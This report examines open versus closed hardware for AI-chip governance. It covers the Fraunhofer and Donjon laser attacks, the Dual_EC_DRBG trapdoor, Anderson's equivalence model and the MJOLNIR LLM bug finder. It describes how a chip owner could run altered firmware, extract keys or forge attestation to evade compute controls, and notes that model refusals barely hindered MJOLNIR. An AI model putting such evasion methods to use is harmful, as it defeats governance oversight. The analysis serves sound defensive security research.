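lowRISC doesn't test fault injection on reprogrammable prototypes, because the results don't translate reliably to a finished chip. Someone has to attack real silicon. For this the OpenTitan partners have built a public testing framework with more than 230 tests, which lowRISC describes as covering the entire design. Special firmware puts the chip into a known state and signals on a pin when the sensitive operation begins, so that the laboratory can time its laser or start recording. Afterwards the firmware checks for corrupted registers and alerts, and reports back. Some tests isolate a single instruction or circuit, and others attack the finished cryptographic software.

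In 2026, Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, announced the results of a laboratory evaluation of engineering samples and production chips from Nuvoton. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes a very strong attacker with physical access to the chip. The team opened packages by chemical etching and precision milling, and located the important circuits by the faint light that working transistors emit. The laboratory's equipment covers side-channel measurement and fault injection by laser and electromagnetic pulse. The targets included the Ibex processor, the memory, the encryption engines and the accelerator for large-number arithmetic. For each, the team asked whether an attacker could extract keys or divert the program.

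This attacker resembles the hostile owner of an AI chip much more closely than the one in Caliptra's specification, which excludes attacks that open the package. But Fraunhofer names no specific weakness and gives no success rates for its attacks or estimates of the effort involved. Its press release, *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, mentions "several hardening measures" that will benefit future tape-outs and deployments, but doesn't list them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the team extracted a key from a production chip, or whether the chips already in Chromebooks have a flaw that only new silicon can fix.

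Fraunhofer carried out the evaluation in cooperation with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, although the release calls it independent. lowRISC supplied expertise and custom test firmware, and Fraunhofer joined the OpenTitan coalition as an official testing partner. This cooperation makes the attacks better, because the testers don't spend months working out how the chip is organised. But it also makes the results harder to trust, at least for a government that distrusts the makers.

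Fraunhofer says others can reproduce the work because the design and the test catalogue are open. But they would need chips that accept the test firmware, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan* notes that Nuvoton's chips are not sold on the open market. They would also need detailed results to compare with their own. A regulator could ask for the chips and the results.

A Common Criteria certificate would be stronger evidence than an announcement. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products, in which a licensed laboratory tests a product against published requirements and a government body oversees the work. lowRISC is aiming for AVA_VAN.5, the scheme's most demanding level of vulnerability analysis. It also aims to comply with PP-0084, a set of requirements for security chips, and PP-0117, a similar set for security blocks inside larger chips.

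lowRISC describes OpenTitan as designed to meet the requirements of Common Criteria and of FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptography, but claims no certificate under either. Two existing certificates are easy to mistake for OpenTitan's. Fraunhofer's Common Criteria certification at EAL 7, the top assurance level, applies to its laboratory site. Nuvoton's current FIPS 140-3 certificate, which NIST, the US standards agency, lists as *Certificate #5171*, is for a different security chip.

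### How a public design can hide a trapdoor

All these methods detect differences between what a chip does and what its designers say it should do (a change made at the factory is a separate problem). They are of little use if the weakness is in the specification itself. The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US government standardised in 2006. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites long-standing speculation that the National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened it. The algorithm was public from the start, and the suspicion concerns two constants in it.

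The generator uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives the point sP. This is easy to compute, but working backwards from P and sP to find s is infeasible. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, and at each step it does the following, where x(·) means the first coordinate of a point:

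1. It outputs x(sQ).
2. It replaces s with x(sP).

An ordinary observer who sees x(sQ) can't find s, so the next output stays unpredictable. But suppose the person who chose the constants made sure that P = dQ for some number d, and kept d secret. That person can recover the point sQ from its first coordinate and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, which lets the person compute every later output and any encryption keys made from those outputs. The curve's equation gives two candidates for sQ, but both lead to the same secret number. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the person only has to try 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next output.

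To everyone else, P and Q look like any other two points. Some number d connects every such pair, so its existence doesn't show that anyone knows it. Two outside reviewers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft, publicly pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2007, but they could not establish from the constants whether anyone knew d.

A chip that implements Dual_EC_DRBG correctly would pass formal verification even though the algorithm contains a trapdoor. Someone could hide a similar weakness in several parts of a governance block. One is the set of secret constants that a manufacturer inserts before tape-out, which outsiders never see. Another is the threshold at which a tamper sensor raises the alarm, because a slightly lenient setting would look like a reasonable attempt to avoid false alarms.

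### Would justifying every choice be enough?

Aarne and Petrie propose a detailed international review in which the designers justify each design choice to partners who don't trust them. A choice would count as suspicious if it served the stated purpose no better than the alternatives and nobody could explain it.

This would have worked well on Dual_EC_DRBG. The designers could have derived Q by hashing a published phrase, which would have made it infeasible to arrange a known d in advance. If they had refused, their partners could have rejected the constant without proving that a trapdoor existed. That is a big improvement on ordinary review, where the critic has to find the flaw.

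Justifying each design choice works less well when several options are defensible. If a design involves 20 choices with two good options each, its designers could arrive at about a million designs and justify every one. A government that secretly knew of an attack on one of those designs could argue for it, choice by choice, with sound reasons. Even constants made by hashing a phrase can be manipulated, because someone can try a million phrases and publish the one that gives the most convenient result. Partners can prevent this if each commits to a random number before seeing the others' and the standard uses a combination of them all. They could also draw lots between circuit designs that all of them accept, but choices in a chip depend on one another, and some combinations would be slow or wouldn't fit together.

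Governments may also have honest reasons for withholding a justification. Aarne and Petrie's other example of a suspected standard is DES, an American cipher from the 1970s whose unexplained tables attracted suspicion for years. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, revealed that the team had built the tables to resist a powerful attack that was not yet public. They had kept their reasons secret because explaining the tables would have taught others the attack. Intelligence agencies reviewing a governance chip would face the same problem whenever their best argument for or against the design depended on secret information.

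Aarne and Petrie concede that sufficiently suspicious states may accept only a completely new, jointly made design. They think this is most likely for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because physical defences are harder to verify formally than logic. Joint design lets each side object before a choice is fixed, but either side could still steer the choice between defensible options. A new processor would also lack the years of testing and correction that Earl Grey has had.

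Aarne and Petrie's fallback is to have each of two rival blocs make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither side then has to find a backdoor in the other's chip, because a backdoor that changes the output causes a mismatch. Using two processors would cost more, but Aarne and Petrie think it would be tolerable if the cost rose from, for example, 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the AI chip inside. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, though they might nest one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. The comparison also would not reveal a trapdoor in the shared specification. If the specification called for Dual_EC_DRBG with the suspect constants, both processors would contain the trapdoor even if they were built faithfully.

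## What does publication give an attacker who owns the chip?

Publishing a design lets governments search it for trapdoors, but it also lets people who plan to break the rules study it, and in AI governance those people are likely to work for the chip's owner. Phone makers mostly worry about a thief with one stolen device and little time, whereas a data-centre operator has thousands of identical accelerators and keeps them for years. Its engineers can destroy a few in a laboratory while studying them, then use what they learn on the rest. A flaw in the read-only code or the logic would stay useful for as long as the operator owned the chips because, as MacDonald and colleagues point out, manufacture fixes both permanently in every device.

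An owner could attack a governance block in two main ways. One is to make the block run altered firmware that ignores an expired licence. The other is to extract its secret keys and use them to sign false statements on an ordinary computer.

### What the source code saves, and what it leaves out

Without the source code, an attacker has to reverse-engineer the chip. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that involve reverse engineering, divides this work into a physical part and a functional part. In the physical part, a laboratory takes the silicon out of its package, removes the layers one at a time and photographs each under an electron microscope, taking up to 1,000 images per layer. Software then stitches the images together, traces the wires, identifies the gates and produces a netlist. In the functional part, engineers work out what the gates do,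 for example which ones form a block, which wires carry data and where the control logic is. This part has no fixed sequence of steps and depends heavily on the chip.

Published RTL spares an attacker most of the work of figuring out how the design functions. It includes the names of the blocks and signals, and it shows which small piece of logic decides whether a signature is valid. The attacker still has to do physical work to find that logic on the silicon, but the published design makes this easier too, because the attacker can search an extracted netlist for known circuits.

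An attacker can also use the source to practise, by simulating the design and injecting faults to see which ones matter. The fault-analysis tool SYNFI is open source too, and a list of gates whose failure goes undetected is as useful to an attacker as to a designer. Nasahl and colleagues, who built SYNFI, acknowledge that attackers could find weaknesses in OpenTitan by reading its public design, and conclude that OpenTitan's engineers must verify the countermeasures rigorously.

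These savings are hard to quantify. In one case study by Hepp and colleagues, knowledge from reverse engineering cut the time needed for a laser attack by a factor of several hundred. Published RTL would probably save less time because, unlike reverse engineering, it does not reveal where the gates are on the silicon.

The public files don't include the layout, the device secret or the manufacturer's secret constants. They also don't show how the real tamper sensors respond to a laser. Attackers who work from the RTL have the same problem as auditors, because the manufacturer's netlist may differ from it. Like auditors, they would have overestimated the protection of the signal that erases OpenTitan's flash memory.

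### The laser attack on TROPIC01

An attack on TROPIC01, the auditable chip in one of Trezor's hardware wallets, gives some idea of how much the published source helps an attacker in practice. Ledger Donjon, the security research team of Trezor's competitor Ledger, describes the attack in *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*. The chip's maker, Tropic Square, publishes the chip's RTL and firmware but keeps the laser detectors and the main processor's boot code closed. Donjon started on 23 December 2025 and had its first success just under five weeks later, on 26 January 2026.

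TROPIC01 checks a signature before it installs new firmware and again whenever it starts up. A small coprocessor does the calculation and reports the result to the main processor. The coprocessor's boot code is public, and Donjon saw from it that a few instructions at the end determine the result. The code also makes the final comparison only once, although a related routine elsewhere in the coprocessor's firmware makes it twice to guard against faults. Donjon correctly guessed that a single fault near the end might be enough. With one laser pulse during the update and another during start-up, the team got the chip to install and run firmware that Tropic Square had never signed. The two steps together took about an hour on average.

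The source therefore helped Donjon choose the right moment. The published update format also let the team prepare an altered file that passed every check except the signature. The team learned the rest through laboratory work. Measurements of the chip's power use showed when the coprocessor was busy. The team located the coprocessor on the silicon by firing pulses at one position after another and noting where a valid signature failed verification. The team never established what the pulse does to the circuit.

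Donjon could probably have succeeded without the source, though more slowly. The signature scheme, Ed25519, is a public standard, and its verification ends with a comparison, so the end of the calculation is a natural target.

Donjon also had chips from Tropic Square on which the laser detectors could be turned off, which may have mattered as much. It could use them to look for vulnerable positions without setting off alarms. Some of the same positions still worked on a fresh chip with the detectors on, in some cases without triggering any alarm, so keeping the detector design closed had not been enough to protect the chip. The maker of a governance block could publish the RTL and still restrict who gets chips with detectors that can be turned off, but independent testers would need some of them.

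### Did the secrets hold?

The MAC-and-Destroy hardware block in TROPIC01 releases a stored secret only when given the correct input, and it limits the number of attempts. The main processor cannot read the block's keys, even when running an attacker's firmware. Donjon spent a month trying to get past this barrier and initially failed.

Tropic Square's engineers then found a way around the barrier themselves. They told Donjon that a weakness existed but not what it was. Donjon tried again and found a set of vulnerabilities that together defeat MAC-and-Destroy completely, but only if the attacker can already run firmware on the chip.

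Other secrets had less protection from the start. Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) reports that only the normal firmware protects the user's stored data and private elliptic-curve keys, so altered firmware can read them. Trezor's *TROPIC01 chip vulnerability disclosure* adds that an attacker can extract the material that proves a device is genuine.

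After a month with the published source, a skilled team still lagged behind the engineers who designed the chip. Learning only that a weakness existed was then enough for the team to find one. Security notices about a governance block would give the chip's owner the same kind of hint, even without details.

An attacker who obtained the attestation material could impersonate the chip, which would be especially serious for governance. A block that used DICE might hold up better against the same laser attack, because altered firmware couldn't sign as the approved version unless the attacker also disturbed the hashing or reached the device secret. But the altered firmware would still run and could ignore an expired licence, so the attack might defeat enforcement even if attestation remained reliable.

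### How the maker responded

Tropic Square acknowledged the flaw promptly, warned its business customers and agreed with Donjon to publish on 3 June 2026. Every production chip has the flaw, and no firmware update can remove it. As a stopgap, the company recommended disabling the maintenance mode in which the chip accepts updates, and sent Donjon five chips configured that way. Donjon used an extra fault to force the chips back into maintenance mode and still completed the attack in under an hour.

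Tropic Square expects to have corrected chips by the end of 2026. It is withholding the details of the MAC-and-Destroy weakness until spring 2027 to reduce the risk of misuse. So even a company that markets its chip as open finds temporary secrecy useful when it can't patch a flaw.

Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) rates the severity as medium, at 5.7 out of 10. An attacker needs physical possession of the chip, the skill to grind open its package, and laboratory equipment costing more than €30,000. The company suggests that the risk may be low if the device is in a building with strict access controls. That is reasonable for most customers, but the owner of a governed accelerator runs the access controls, and €30,000 is roughly the price of one high-end accelerator.

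Scale is a bigger obstacle for such an owner, because the attacker has to fire the laser again every time the chip starts up. If a governance block had the same weakness and each chip took an hour, 10,000 accelerators would take one laser bench almost 14 months of continuous work, not counting the time to open the packages. The opened packages would also be evidence for an inspector. Stealing keys is more convenient, because the attacker needs the laser only once per chip.

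### The record of closed chips

Closed chips have had serious flaws too, including chips that had passed security certification. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes one in a software library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips. An RSA key pair, commonly used for signing and encryption, depends on two large prime numbers that nobody else should be able to guess. Infineon's library chose primes with a particular structure, so anyone with the public key could calculate the private one. For a common key length, this cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing time and required no physical access to the chip.

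The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria. Nemec and colleagues found it in January 2017 and confirmed some 760,000 vulnerable keys. Affected products included citizens' identity documents and the chips that computers use for trusted boot. Secrecy did little to stop the researchers, who studied the statistics of keys exported from smartcards and didn't reverse-engineer the chip or the library. It may have delayed the flaw's discovery, since a cryptographer reading the code could well have questioned the odd choice of primes.

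EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software, lasted even longer. It is a side channel that lets an attacker with physical access extract the secret key a device uses for digital signatures. Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab disclosed it in 2024 and reported that it had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's information security office apparently had the flaw and needed new certificates with updated software.

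Owners could update some of the Infineon products, but nobody could repair the protection that Ender, Moradi and Paar broke in *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2020). Xilinx makes FPGAs, chips whose logic the customer sets by loading a configuration file. Its 7-Series FPGAs accept encrypted files so that outsiders can't copy or alter the customer's design, but they act on parts of the file before checking that it is genuine. Ender and colleagues used this flaw to make a chip decrypt its own file and put the result, 32 bits at a time, where they could read it. They recovered one complete design in 3 hours and 42 minutes without sophisticated tools, and they could also forge files that the chip would accept.

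Xilinx confirmed within a day that only new silicon would fix the problem. The 7-Series accounted for about 35 per cent of its revenue at the time.

The circuit design was not public, but the flaw was visible in Xilinx's public documentation. Ender and colleagues could not repeat the attack on newer Xilinx chips. They suspect that the company added a continuous integrity check, but also note that details of the newer file format are not public. If the missing documentation stopped them, secrecy is protecting those chips, at least for now.

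### Why these cases don't settle the question

Researchers broke TROPIC01 about half a year after it went into production, while ROCA took about five years to surface and EUCLEAK took 14. This is weak evidence that openness brings flaws to light sooner. TROPIC01 went into production only in mid-2025, so no flaw in it could have stayed hidden for 14 years. ROCA and EUCLEAK are also famous partly because they went unnoticed for so long. If a closed manufacturer finds a flaw early and quietly fixes it in the next version, the public never hears about it.

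Confidentiality agreements hide other cases. Trezor says it tested a widely used closed security chip in 2019 and found vulnerabilities that such an agreement prevented it from publishing. Trezor has a commercial interest in this claim because it promotes TROPIC01 as the open alternative. If such cases are common, the public record makes closed chips look safer than they are.

Openness can distort the record in the other direction, since an open chip may have more known flaws only because more people have looked for them. Published source and a maker willing to supply samples attract researchers, and Ledger had a business reason to examine a chip in a competitor's wallet. The record also leaves out anyone who breaks a chip, open or closed, and keeps the flaw secret to use it.

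The cases also involve very different mistakes. ROCA was bad mathematics in software, and the Xilinx flaw was a check in the wrong order. Neither shows how much longer Donjon would have needed on TROPIC01 without the source. A government could measure how much the source helps an attacker by giving the same chip to two equally skilled teams and the source code to only one of them. The test would cost little compared with a data centre.

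So far, the cases show only that serious flaws survived for years despite secrecy and certification, and that publishing a design did not keep a serious flaw out of a finished product.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

The classic argument for publication comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly after a leak, but replacing the system takes far longer. Ender and colleagues appeal to this principle when they recommend considering open hardware for future designs, and they name OpenTitan as a step in that direction.

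Kerckhoffs assumed, however, that the enemy would not have the key. A governance block's key is inside a chip held by the person most likely to attack it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) favours open hardware but accepts that an open design needs physical protection for its key.

Physical protection has a much smaller safety margin than a cipher. Guessing a 128-bit key is hopeless even if the attacker knows the algorithm. Breaking TROPIC01's signature check took five weeks, so information that saved even one week would matter. That is a reason not to publish where the sensors are or what triggers them. TROPIC01's makers kept its laser detectors closed, and the analog sensors in OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip are also closed.

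This secrecy has some value, but it protects less once attackers have studied the chip. Donjon got past the closed detectors by trial and error. Once one laboratory has mapped a chip's sensors, it can share the map, and the sensors will be in much the same places on every chip of that model. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* argues that openness makes it easier to estimate a design's worst-case security, and that the drawbacks of secrecy will outweigh its benefits as research advances. The claim about secrecy is a forecast, so designers choosing sensors today can't rely on it.

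Designers can also replace some secrecy with randomness. If a chip waits for a random time before checking a signature, an attacker who has read the code still doesn't know exactly when to inject a fault. This makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but an owner can make many attempts.

### Who would learn something new?

Aarne and Petrie answer the case for secrecy differently. They argue that the main attackers on an international system would be the participating states, which would presumably know how it works anyway, so openness would mostly benefit independent reviewers. They make this argument about the procedures for overseeing production, but it also applies to the chip's design. If two rival powers had both reviewed a governance block before agreeing to use it, neither would learn much from the published RTL. Both could probably afford to reverse-engineer the chip in any case.

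The argument is weaker for companies, criminal groups and states outside the agreement, because they would not have taken part in the review and publication would save them real work. How much this matters depends on how many chips they need to compromise. Aarne and Petrie say that evading rules on AI development would take many compromised chips, which makes chip-by-chip laser attacks a poor method. Fine-tuning or running a model in violation of the rules might take only a few, and stealing a powerful model from the protected system might take just one.

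A small group that only wants some computing power has an easier option than attacking a governance block with a laser, since Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious actors could still get small amounts of computing power outside the system. But to steal a model, the group needs a chip that other protected chips will trust with the model. A group with one such accelerator, a €30,000 laboratory and the published source is a plausible attacker. Guards and locked doors help again if the chip's owner wants to keep the model safe, but not if the thief works for the owner, or if the owner rents the chip to a developer and wants to steal that developer's model.

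Participating governments could publish the logic and share the details of the tamper sensors and the enclosure only with one another. Petrie and Aarne treat the guarantee processor and the enclosure as separate parts that different organisations might design. Small groups of attackers would lack the information most useful for a physical attack. But outside experts could no longer check the enclosure, which is where Aarne and Petrie think a hidden weakness would be hardest to spot, and non-participating countries would have to take it on trust. Several governments, their contractors and their laboratories would also handle the details, so the designers would have to assume that the details would eventually leak.

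## Will defenders or attackers find the remaining flaws first?

A published governance block will attract people who want to fix its flaws and people who want to exploit them. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that publication helps both groups equally, given the standard assumptions about how testing makes software more reliable. Chips break one of those assumptions, because nobody can correct their logic after manufacture. AI agents have also made it easier to search for flaws, so which group benefits more now depends largely on who searches before tape-out.

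### Anderson's equivalence result

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* treats the search for flaws as random testing. Suppose an hour of searching has a small chance εᵢ of exposing flaw i. The flaw then stays hidden for t hours with probability e^(−εᵢt). If defenders search for t hours and fix everything they find, an attacker who starts afterwards will find flaws at an hourly rate of

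E(t) = Σ εᵢe^(−εᵢt) ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the design was to begin with.

The rate falls slowly because a large design contains flaws of every degree of rarity, and testing removes the easy ones first. Anderson's appendix derives a distribution in which about as many flaws take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as take 1,000 to 10,000. In symbols, the number of flaws per unit of ε is K/ε, and adding up their contributions gives

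∫ (K/ε) · ε · e^(−εt) dε = K/t

If K is 1, defenders must therefore search for 10,000 hours before an attacker needs 10,000 hours, on average, to find a flaw.

Now suppose that hiding the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 4 and the defenders work for 10,000 hours, the result depends on who has the source.

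| Who has the source | Defenders' work, in hours with source | Attacker's hours per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nobody | 2,500 | 2,500 × 4 = 10,000 |
| Defenders only | 10,000 | 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 |

The first two rows show Anderson's equivalence. Without the source, the defenders leave four times as many findable flaws, but the attacker takes four times as long to find each one.

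The third row favours secrecy and is the usual position of a company with a closed product. Anderson argues that this advantage soon disappears in commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source eventually do far more testing than the company's own staff. A root of trust has few such testers, so the third row probably describes a closed security chip quite well. An open project could match it only by attracting four times as much defensive work, or 40,000 hours in this example. Publishing the design doesn't guarantee that much work. Anderson points out that a component's security depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, and that volunteers find testing boring.

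### Where the assumptions fail

Anderson's result assumes that there are enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, that the flaws are independent and similarly distributed, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found.

The assumption that people find flaws independently can fail badly in security hardware. Anderson's example is the cryptographic processors that banks use to protect cash card PINs. For most of two decades, few people outside the payment industry took an interest in them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more quickly followed, and the technology soon offered little protection. A published attack on a governance block could likewise show others where to look for more flaws.

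Flaws that are very hard to find favour the attacker, even when they are independent. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) describes a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has only a 0.1 per cent chance of having found that flaw. This is a reason to keep a governance block small, since a small design has room for fewer flaws.

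The assumption that flaws are fixed promptly fails most clearly for chips. Suppose defenders search for 10,000 hours before tape-out and another 90,000 afterwards. An attacker would then need 100,000 hours per flaw in software that everyone updates promptly, but only 10,000 in a finished chip, because defenders can fix the flaws they find after tape-out only in the next chip.

The date of publication therefore matters. If a company publishes its RTL on the day the chip goes on sale, outside reviewers can't improve that chip, but attackers can use every flaw they find. If it publishes from the start of the design, attackers also get more time, but a defender may find and fix the flaws they keep secret before tape-out. OpenTitan and Caliptra develop their code in public, so they get some of this benefit. But 28 months passed between Earl Grey's tape-out and the first Chromebook sales, and flaws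 that outsiders found in that time came too late to fix in the first chips unless firmware could work around them.

Early review finds many flaws. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra version 0.9, including the boot ROM (the read-only code that runs first), in August and September 2023. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists 26 vulnerabilities, all of which the Caliptra team addressed before the report came out.

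### A flaw in Caliptra's boot ROM

Later versions still had flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one that the Caliptra project disclosed in August 2026 in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of its boot ROM. During a firmware update, the ROM reads the new firmware from memory outside the Caliptra block, checks it and then loads it. The ROM didn't confirm that this memory was at the address the manufacturer had configured, so an attacker could point the ROM to a different address and swap the firmware between the check and the loading.

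Caliptra would then run the altered firmware and keep reporting the measurement of the original. DICE is supposed to give altered firmware a different identity, but that depends on the ROM measuring the code that actually runs. A remote inspector would see a valid signature on an approved version.

The project rates the flaw's severity as medium (5.6 out of 10) because the attacker must already control the firmware of the controller that starts up the rest of the chip. That may be less of an obstacle for an owner with years of access to the hardware. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists ROM version 2.1.2 as unaffected, but that helps only chips not yet made. Neither entry names a shipping chip with the flawed ROM, so the flaw may have been found before any affected chip shipped.

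### How MJOLNIR searches for flaws

MacDonald and colleagues found their 64 confirmed bugs in Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT with MJOLNIR, a system that runs ordinary commercial language models as a team of agents. The system's main difficulty is that faulty root-of-trust code may not crash, and correct code can look wrong. OpenTitan, for example, stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that one flipped bit can't turn one into the other. It also repeats checks it has just passed. A generic tool may report a repeated check as a mistake, or miss a place where the repetition is absent but needed.

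MJOLNIR therefore gives its agents information about the project and makes them argue for their findings:

1. A "project expert" agent reads the code and documents, then summarises which inputs each part trusts and which odd-looking code is deliberate.
2. A separate auditor agent examines each source file, using the summary and a threat model of at most 90 lines.
3. Another agent merges findings that have the same cause.
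4. A sceptical reviewer rejects findings that the code and the threat model don't support.
5. A further agent tries to write a test that triggers each surviving flaw in the project's own simulator or test system.
6. The reviewer checks the test. An automatic check also refuses to count a test as proof if the agent changed the code under examination.

An early prototype found a typical flaw of this kind, in which Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to issue them. Nothing crashed, and an agent could recognise the error only if it knew which senders Caliptra trusts. OSV's *Unverified AXI Address in Subsystem Mode Commands Enables Denial of Service* (2026) rates the flaw medium, at 6.8.

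MacDonald and colleagues scanned five targets once each with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models.

| Target | Lines of code | Findings | Confirmed by maintainers | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl Grey RTL, top level | 23,500 | 5 | 5 | $146 |
| OpenTitan's first updatable boot stage | 1,300 | 3 | 3 | $47 |
| Caliptra's controller ROM and protocols | 12,800 | 10 | 9 | $114 |
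| Caliptra's identity service for other chip parts | 14,300 | 0 | – | $39 |
| OpenPRoT services | 7,800 | 11 | 10 | $60 |

The 27 confirmed findings cost about $15 each, not counting the time people spent checking them. The agents reproduced all five Earl Grey flaws in simulation. Their scan of the chip covered only the top level, which connects the chip's blocks and includes parts such as the alert handler, so it was far from a full audit.

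To learn what MJOLNIR misses, MacDonald and colleagues ran it on an older release of Caliptra's core firmware with 34 security bugs that maintainers later fixed. They chose only bugs fixed after the models' training data ended, so the fixes were unlikely to be in that data. MJOLNIR found 10 of the bugs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. The best single agent, without MJOLNIR's team and reviews, found 7 and 12 respectively.

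Even with the better model, MJOLNIR reported only half of the bugs. Many of the bugs that both models missed depended on an outside standard or on what the hardware keeps locked after a reset, which an agent can't easily see in one source file. MJOLNIR's reviewer caused other misses. With Flash, the auditors found 18 of the 34 bugs, but the reviewer dismissed 8 of those 18, including the boot ROM flaw that makes Caliptra attest to the wrong firmware. The study includes no comparable test for RTL, so the five flaws found in Earl Grey don't show how many remain.

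### How far to trust the count

MacDonald and colleagues counted a bug again each time another run found it, so the total of 64 isn't a count of distinct bugs. Nine runs on Caliptra's runtime firmware produced 37 of the confirmed findings.

The flaws also include missing safeguards, such as the repeated checks that the project's rules require to protect against fault injection. Such a gap isn't a working break-in on its own, because an attacker also needs another capability, typically a physical attack. It still matters for a governance block, because the chip's owner may well have a laser for injecting faults.

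Human reviewers disagreed about where to draw this line. Several Caliptra maintainers judged findings from MJOLNIR and from simpler agents without knowing which system had produced them. They agreed on only 51 per cent of the 56 findings that more than one of them judged, no better than chance by the standard statistical measure. One reviewer rejected 15 of the 56 and another rejected 32, mostly because the second gave more weight to whether an attacker could use the flaw on its own. MacDonald and colleagues then settled the 26 disputes themselves, accepting 20 of the findings. Excluding the disputed findings would have reduced MJOLNIR's confirmed findings with Flash from 24 to 18, still with no false alarms.

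Four of the five authors did the work at Google, which backs both OpenTitan and Caliptra, and one of them lists Caliptra as his affiliation. They know the code well and had good access to the maintainers, but they were evaluating their own tool on projects they had an interest in. Reproducing a flaw in a simulator is more objective evidence than an opinion, though a simulator isn't the finished chip.

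### Who benefits from cheap searches?

Maintainers benefit most while a design can still change. Three root-of-trust repositories already run MJOLNIR on proposed code changes, and it scanned more than 800 in four months. A flaw that maintainers catch at this stage never reaches a mask. Scanning Earl Grey's top level 20 times before tape-out would cost about $3,000, a trivial part of a chip's budget.

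An attacker can run the same search. MacDonald and colleagues link to a public repository for MJOLNIR, and adding a new project takes four configuration files. MJOLNIR can also use models that run on the attacker's own computers, where no AI company can see the search. The safeguards in commercial models were little obstacle in the study, which recorded 11 refusals over 34 runs. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* describes another free tool, from the Dutch security firm Hadrian, that guides AI coding agents through a search of source code.

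A maintainer who scans first can still miss flaws that an attacker will find, because repeated scans of the same code turn up different issues. In five runs on Caliptra's runtime firmware with the same model, MJOLNIR reported 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one run and 3 appeared in all five. On average, 67 per cent of the issues in one run also appeared in at least one of the other four. A maintainer who ran four scans and fixed everything they reported would therefore leave about a third of the issues in an attacker's fifth scan, or roughly three flaws. Different models overlapped even less. Three models reported 44 issues between them, and 36 of them were each found by only one model.

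These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many issues remain. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey has missed from the number it saw only once or twice. Here, 16 issues appeared in only one run and five in exactly two, so the usual formula gives (4/5) × 16² / (2 × 5), or about 20 more issues that the same tool could find. The five runs would then have found a little over half of what the tool can find. The estimate is shaky, because MacDonald and colleagues matched issues by their location in the code and may have counted some bugs twice. But if it is roughly right, maintainers could find everything one tool can find for a few thousand dollars, which would leave defenders much better off than in Anderson's case of a million rare flaws.

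Defenders can't check a design before tape-out with tools that don't exist yet. The stronger model found 17 of the known bugs, while the weaker one found 10, and an accelerator made in 2027 may still be in use several model generations later. Maintainers of patchable software can scan again with each new model and send out fixes. With a fixed chip, an attacker would apply the newer tools to a design that defenders could no longer change.

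This gives a closed design an advantage that Anderson's equivalence doesn't account for, because attackers would have to reverse-engineer its logic before they could give it to a new model. An open project can compensate by using several models to review its design heavily before tape-out, and by putting as little as possible into the parts it can't change afterward.

### Disclosing a flaw that nobody can patch

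With ordinary software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, gives it some months to release a fix, and then publishes. Anderson writes that makers may do little without the threat of publication, and recalls one that spent an entire nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame.

The deadline works less well if the maker can't fix the chips already in use, because publication then tells every attacker about the flaw without giving owners a patch. Anderson cites an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that publishing and fixing flaws may do net harm even in software. If flaws are plentiful and independent, removing one hardly improves the patched systems, but publishing it makes the unpatched ones trivial to attack. Chips with a flawed ROM can never be patched, so they would remain exposed permanently.

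Keeping a flaw secret also carries risks for AI governance. If the flaw lets a chip attest to firmware it isn't running, inspectors who don't know about it will keep accepting false attestations. They therefore need to know which chip versions are affected, even if the public doesn't yet need the details.

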